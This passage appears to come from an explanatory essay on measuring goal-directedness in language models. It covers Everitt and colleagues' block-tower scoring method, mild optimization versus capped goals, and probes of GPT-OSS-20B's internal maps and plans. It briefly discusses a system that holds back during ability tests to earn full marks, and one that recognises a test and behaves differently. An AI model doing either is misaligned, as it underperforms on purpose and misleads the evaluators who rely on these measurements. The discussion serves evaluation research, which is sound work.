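Changing the environment doesn't show whether a system that falls short is holding back or lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure the relevant abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

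GD = (E[R_π] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

E[R_π] is the system's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of random choices, and E[R_c] is the best average result that the system's capabilities c allow. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the observer has underestimated those capabilities.

Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could in theory handle cases like the stone that can't move. The stone's best possible result is the same as its random one, so its score is 0/0. An undefined score is more accurate than a zero, which might suggest that a better result was possible.

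Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on four main tasks in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks | Estimating heights |
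| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two equal towers | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Build the two equal towers without knowing the heights | All of these |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

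In the first task with five blocks, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model that only has to estimate heights does so accurately enough to build towers of 17.3 cm. If its actual towers average 16.6 cm, its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or 0.70. The 0.2 cm between 17.3 and 17.5 reflects a lack of skill and doesn't lower its score. Everitt and colleagues found the equivalent of the 17.3 cm figure for each real model by running 10,000 simulations with errors drawn from the model's own height estimates.

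The models were three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude, all from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, though they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements.

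No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly for goal-directedness because they built as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a given arrangement, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model more than of the task. They also varied the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

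### How a mild system would score

The formula gives a mild optimizer a score slightly below 1. If the result is again a plan's rank out of 100, random choices average 50.5 and the quantilizing parent's choices average 95.5. If the parent could have identified the best plan, the ceiling is 100 and the score is 45/49.5, or 0.91. A parent who can't tell the plans in the top tenth apart makes the same choices but has a ceiling of 95.5, so the score is 1. The adjustment can therefore separate mildness from incompetence, which the parents' choices alone could not do.

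This works only if the parent isn't mild during the ability test. Suppose the observer measures the parent's ability by asking which plan would raise the most, and the parent names one of the top ten at random. The observer will set the ceiling at 95.5, and the mild parent will score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. A system that is mild about everything, including small tasks, would violate this assumption and could get full marks.

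The score can't distinguish mild optimization from a capped goal when the two lead to the same choices, because it depends only on the policy, the capabilities and the result the observer measures. A parent who maximizes a capped goal, and who picks from the same ten plans with equal probability but could have picked the best one, also scores 0.91 for U. If the observer measures the capped result instead, both parents score 1.

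Suppose an observer thinks that a model is fully maximizing min(height, 16) rather than mildly maximizing height. To test this, the observer can tell the model that every block is at least 8 cm tall, so any two make a tower of at least 16 cm. A maximizer of the capped goal then has no reason to measure anything, but a quantilizer whose base distribution consists of ordinary ways of doing the task would probably measure about as often as before.

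Everitt and colleagues didn't run this experiment. The models' tasks were to build the tallest or most equal towers, and no task set a height that was enough. But one of their findings is indirectly relevant. The models took fewer measurements whichever larger task they were doing, which looks more like a general economy of effort than a target for one kind of tower. That economy could itself be a goal, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that fully maximized tower height minus a penalty for long answers would also stop measuring early.

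### A map inside the model

Behaviour also reflects what a system believes. A robot that misjudges where its dock is may head purposefully for the wrong square. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, as well as watching it move through their text grids.

The researchers tested the model on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no walls to a full maze. The model attempted each grid ten times and was allowed up to 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes alter which moves are right without making the task harder, and none of them made a statistically significant difference to performance.

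Another variation closely resembles Kenton and colleagues' test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it usually left the useless key alone, so it mostly adapted to a change in what the key achieved. When it did pick up the key, it may have done so because of its training, since collecting a key leads to progress in many games.

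Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small networks that predict specific information from a model's activations. One kind used the activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and its best estimates of the model's position and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On 11 × 11 grids, it was right for 76 per cent of squares, compared with only 39 per cent for a simpler, linear probe.

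Arghal and colleagues then compared each of the model's moves with the best move on the decoded map, and found that 82.5 per cent were optimal on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many apparent failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Even on an arbitrary map, a random move would often be optimal, since in open space up to two of the four moves shorten the route. The real grid also accounts for about 87 per cent of the model's moves, more than the decoded map does. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but having more candidates probably also makes it easier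 for a move to count as optimal.

Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's moves from its activations. With activations from just after the model had finished reasoning, it predicted the next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before the reasoning began and 25 per cent by chance. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting all of the next five moves correctly, with an accuracy of 7 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next move.

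### A ranking or a threshold

Internal evidence could distinguish a quantilizer from a maximizer of a capped goal, because the two need different information to reject a plan. A quantilizer must compare the plan with others, while a maximizer of min(U, 2,000) only has to check whether the plan reaches £2,000, at least when enough plans do.

The observer would have to change how the system represents a plan's value and see how its choices change. Finding that the system represents the difference between £2,000 and £9,000 wouldn't be enough, because either parent may have read both figures on the same sheet of paper, and a probe can recover information that a system never uses. If the observer makes the system treat a £1,500 plan as if it raised £3,000, a quantilizer starts choosing that plan and stops choosing the one that used to be tenth. A maximizer of the capped goal also starts choosing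 it, but keeps choosing the other ten, so it picks each of the eleven plans one time in eleven.

The observer could do the same by changing what the plan actually raises. Changing the representation instead is useful when changing the real effect is impractical, or when the system might recognize a test and behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues intend to combine methods in a related way, by applying MEG to utility functions of a network's hidden states.

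Telling mild optimizers from maximizers would be harder with probes that learn to recognize goals from examples. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers who study internals have to start from familiar examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the probe generalizes. They think this makes it no easier to separate a goal from a more finely specified version of it than watching behaviour does. Unless the examples include both quantilizers and maximizers of capped goals, labelled differently, nothing in the training teaches the probe to distinguish them.

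Arghal and colleagues' grids couldn't have revealed the difference either, because each has only one goal square, which the model either reaches or doesn't. A grid with several goals of different value would be more informative. The researchers also changed the model's activations by copying in activations from grids where they had moved the model or its goal. This affected the model's choice of moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacements that broad would probably alter a ranking and a threshold together, so an observer would need more precise ones to find out which of the two a system uses.
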